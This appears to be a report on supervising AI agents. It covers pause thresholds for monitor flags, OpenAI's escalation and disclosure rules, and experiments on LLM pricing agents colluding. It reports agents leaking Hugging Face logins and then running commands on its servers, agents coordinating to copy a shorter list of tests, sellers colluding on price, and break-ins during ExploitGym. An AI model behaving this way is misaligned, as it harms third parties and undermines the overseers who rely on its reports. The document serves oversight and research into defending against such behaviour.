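If a pause costs $500 and prevents $20,000 of harm when the flag is right, the threshold for pausing is 2.4%, so a flag that is right only 8% of the time justifies a pause. Pausing all the flagged runs would prevent $180,000 of harm a week and waste about $50,000 on innocent runs. If the second test takes a day and half the harm occurs in that time, waiting for the result would prevent only $72,000 of harm and waste $1,000. The company should therefore pause first and test afterwards.

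The answer changes if other people are waiting for the agents' work and each pause costs $5,000, because the threshold rises to 20%. Pausing on the first flag would waste $500,000, far more than the harm it prevented, while waiting for the second test would still leave the company $62,000 better off. For the list of twelve tests, waiting does even less harm, because somebody can run all 300 tests before the company releases the code.

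Delay was far more harmful in the package-store case. On 10 July, an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face logins on the board, and about 30 hours later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A week-long investigation would have finished too late. But stopping had drawbacks too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and the research delays as significant.

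An overseer often has options between doing nothing and stopping everything. Making a shared folder read-only keeps existing work available but prevents new messages. Giving private folders to a random half of new runs limits the channel and also serves as an intervention test. When a full stop is necessary, it has to reach every agent involved, because if only one is paused, the others can keep using the shared channel. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

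### OpenAI's rules after the incident

OpenAI now connects its monitors of agents' reasoning to a system that aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. Once paged, they have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and if they fail, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

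The new rule mainly changes the burden of proof. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Now, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong.

The rule would be hard to apply to every flag. Spending half an hour on each of the 109 weekly flags in the invented example would take up to 54 hours of staff time, almost all of it on innocent runs, and staff might start dismissing alerts out of habit. It therefore makes sense to restrict the rule to severe alerts, but quieter coordination, such as sharing a list of tests, may then never trigger it. The monitors look for signs such as deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

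OpenAI still does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, so its planned list of escalation triggers refers to "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". To apply that trigger, a monitor needs a record of which agents the company has allowed to work together, and somebody has to make that record when the agents start.

A competition authority works from nearly the opposite default. It can open an inquiry on the basis of a suspicious screening result, but it cannot treat parallel conduct as an agreement until it finds plus factors or other evidence. In the See-Gaster case, the Swiss authority imposed sanctions about three years after opening its investigation.

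Each approach suits its circumstances. When OpenAI pauses its own test by mistake, it delays its own work and can restart the test. A firm wrongly accused of running a cartel may lose money and reputation that it cannot easily recover. A marketplace that suspended sellers' agents because of flags that are right 8% of the time would mostly hurt honest sellers. The 30-minute rule is therefore a good model for a company supervising its own agents, but a poor one for an authority supervising other people's.

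OpenAI has also adopted rules for disclosing safety incidents to the public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and an employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. Both the wiki and the attack on Hugging Face involved third parties, so the fixed deadlines might not have applied to either.

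The law does not clearly fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. A wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly belong to either category. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

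### Remedies tested in simulated markets

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Two experiments compared such instructions with measures that change what agents gain from colluding.

*Institutional AI* used markets in which two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Economists call this Cournot competition. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each, spread over three pairs of identical models and three pairs of different ones:

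- In the first, nothing discouraged collusion.
- In the second, the agents' instructions included a written ban on it.
- In the third, a public rulebook listed the penalties for signs of coordination and the steps by which a firm could return to good standing. One program turned public market results into cases with evidence attached, and another applied the penalties. The second program could impose only penalties that were in the rulebook, and it recorded each one in a log that allowed additions but no changes.

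Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) with no rules and 5 runs (5.6%) with the rulebook. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

The reduction is large, but its meaning is uncertain because the programs used market results to look for collusion and the researchers used them to measure it. Agents might have learned to avoid the penalized pattern without competing any harder in other ways. A real regulator would face the same difficulty with any published rule.

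Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies in the pricing market designed by Fish and colleagues, with two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The first remedy was a warning in the instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from each seller's profit:

profit shown to the agent = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge)

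The chance of detection rose as average prices rose above the competitive level, and a seller's overcharge accumulated for as long as its own price stayed above that level. If a seller earned 25, its accumulated overcharge was 20 and the chance of detection was 5%, the agent would see a profit of 24, which is 25 minus 5% of 20. The agents did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. The third remedy added another seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive price.

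These are the results with the "profit" wording. The index is calculated from prices instead of profits.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price was 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.38 in the last, because an extra seller lowers it. With the "undercutting" wording, the index was −0.17 without any remedy, so changing one sentence of the instructions lowered prices more than the damages did.

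Damages look like the most practical of Garra's remedies. By the end, they took less than 5% of the sellers' profits on average, yet prices were only about 2% above the competitive level. Adding a seller also lowers prices, but partly through ordinary competition, and a regulator cannot easily create one. However, the damages formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate because a formula simulated the customers. A real authority would have to estimate both, with the same uncertainty about costs that weakens the regret audit. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and seven runs per condition.

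In both experiments, changing the payoffs worked better than a ban or a warning. Instructions may still help. OpenAI found that the software and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But that test changed the software as well as the instructions, and it measured break-ins, which are easier to describe in a rule than matching a rival's price.

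For the coding agents, the equivalent of damages would be scoring each one on whether it ran the tests its own change needed. An agent would then gain nothing by copying a shorter list of tests.

### Who can act when no one sees all the logs

OpenAI could pause the agents, wipe the store and retrain the model because it controlled all three. In a market or on a public website, these powers belong to different organisations.

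| Who | What they can usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm running an agent | That agent's instructions and actions, and sometimes its reasoning | Pause the agent or change its instructions |
| The operator of the shared environment | What every agent posts there, and often who reads it | Remove artifacts, limit access or close the channel |
| The model's provider | Requests from every customer that uses its service | Block requests or retrain the model |
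| A regulator | Whatever records the law lets it demand | Investigate, order changes or impose penalties |

The operator can often act first, because it does not need to know whose agents are involved or what they intended. The wiki's administrator deleted the agents' pages without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the break-in, but it had already replaced the affected credentials, tightened the controls on its servers and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

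If two rival firms rent the same provider's model, that provider may be the only organisation that can see both firms' agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a service that can block a customer's request when it detects misaligned behaviour. Customers can also set up alerts, but this does not turn on automatic stopping, so a firm that uses only alerts still needs somebody to respond to them. If two rivals use different providers, neither provider sees the whole pattern.

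Pooling everyone's logs would solve that problem, but *Institutional AI* notes that firms may have no party they all trust, and that privacy and other laws limit central logging. Showing rival sellers each other's logs could also help them collude, because the logs would reveal how each agent plans to respond to a price cut.

A regulator or independent auditor could compare the logs instead. Each firm could regularly file a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone later altered it. The firm would keep the log private unless a screen of public prices gave the regulator a reason to ask for it. The regulator could then check the log against the fingerprint and line up the two firms' records by time. The fingerprint would not reveal anything a firm had left out of its log from the start, so the regulator would also need to compare the logs with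 the marketplace's records.

AI companies face a similar problem when they cooperate on safety. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reports that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

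The three companies have since planned a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could agree on a common log format and on which incidents companies should report to one another, but it could not make an outside company hand over its logs. Outsiders own most of the websites and marketplaces where agents meet.
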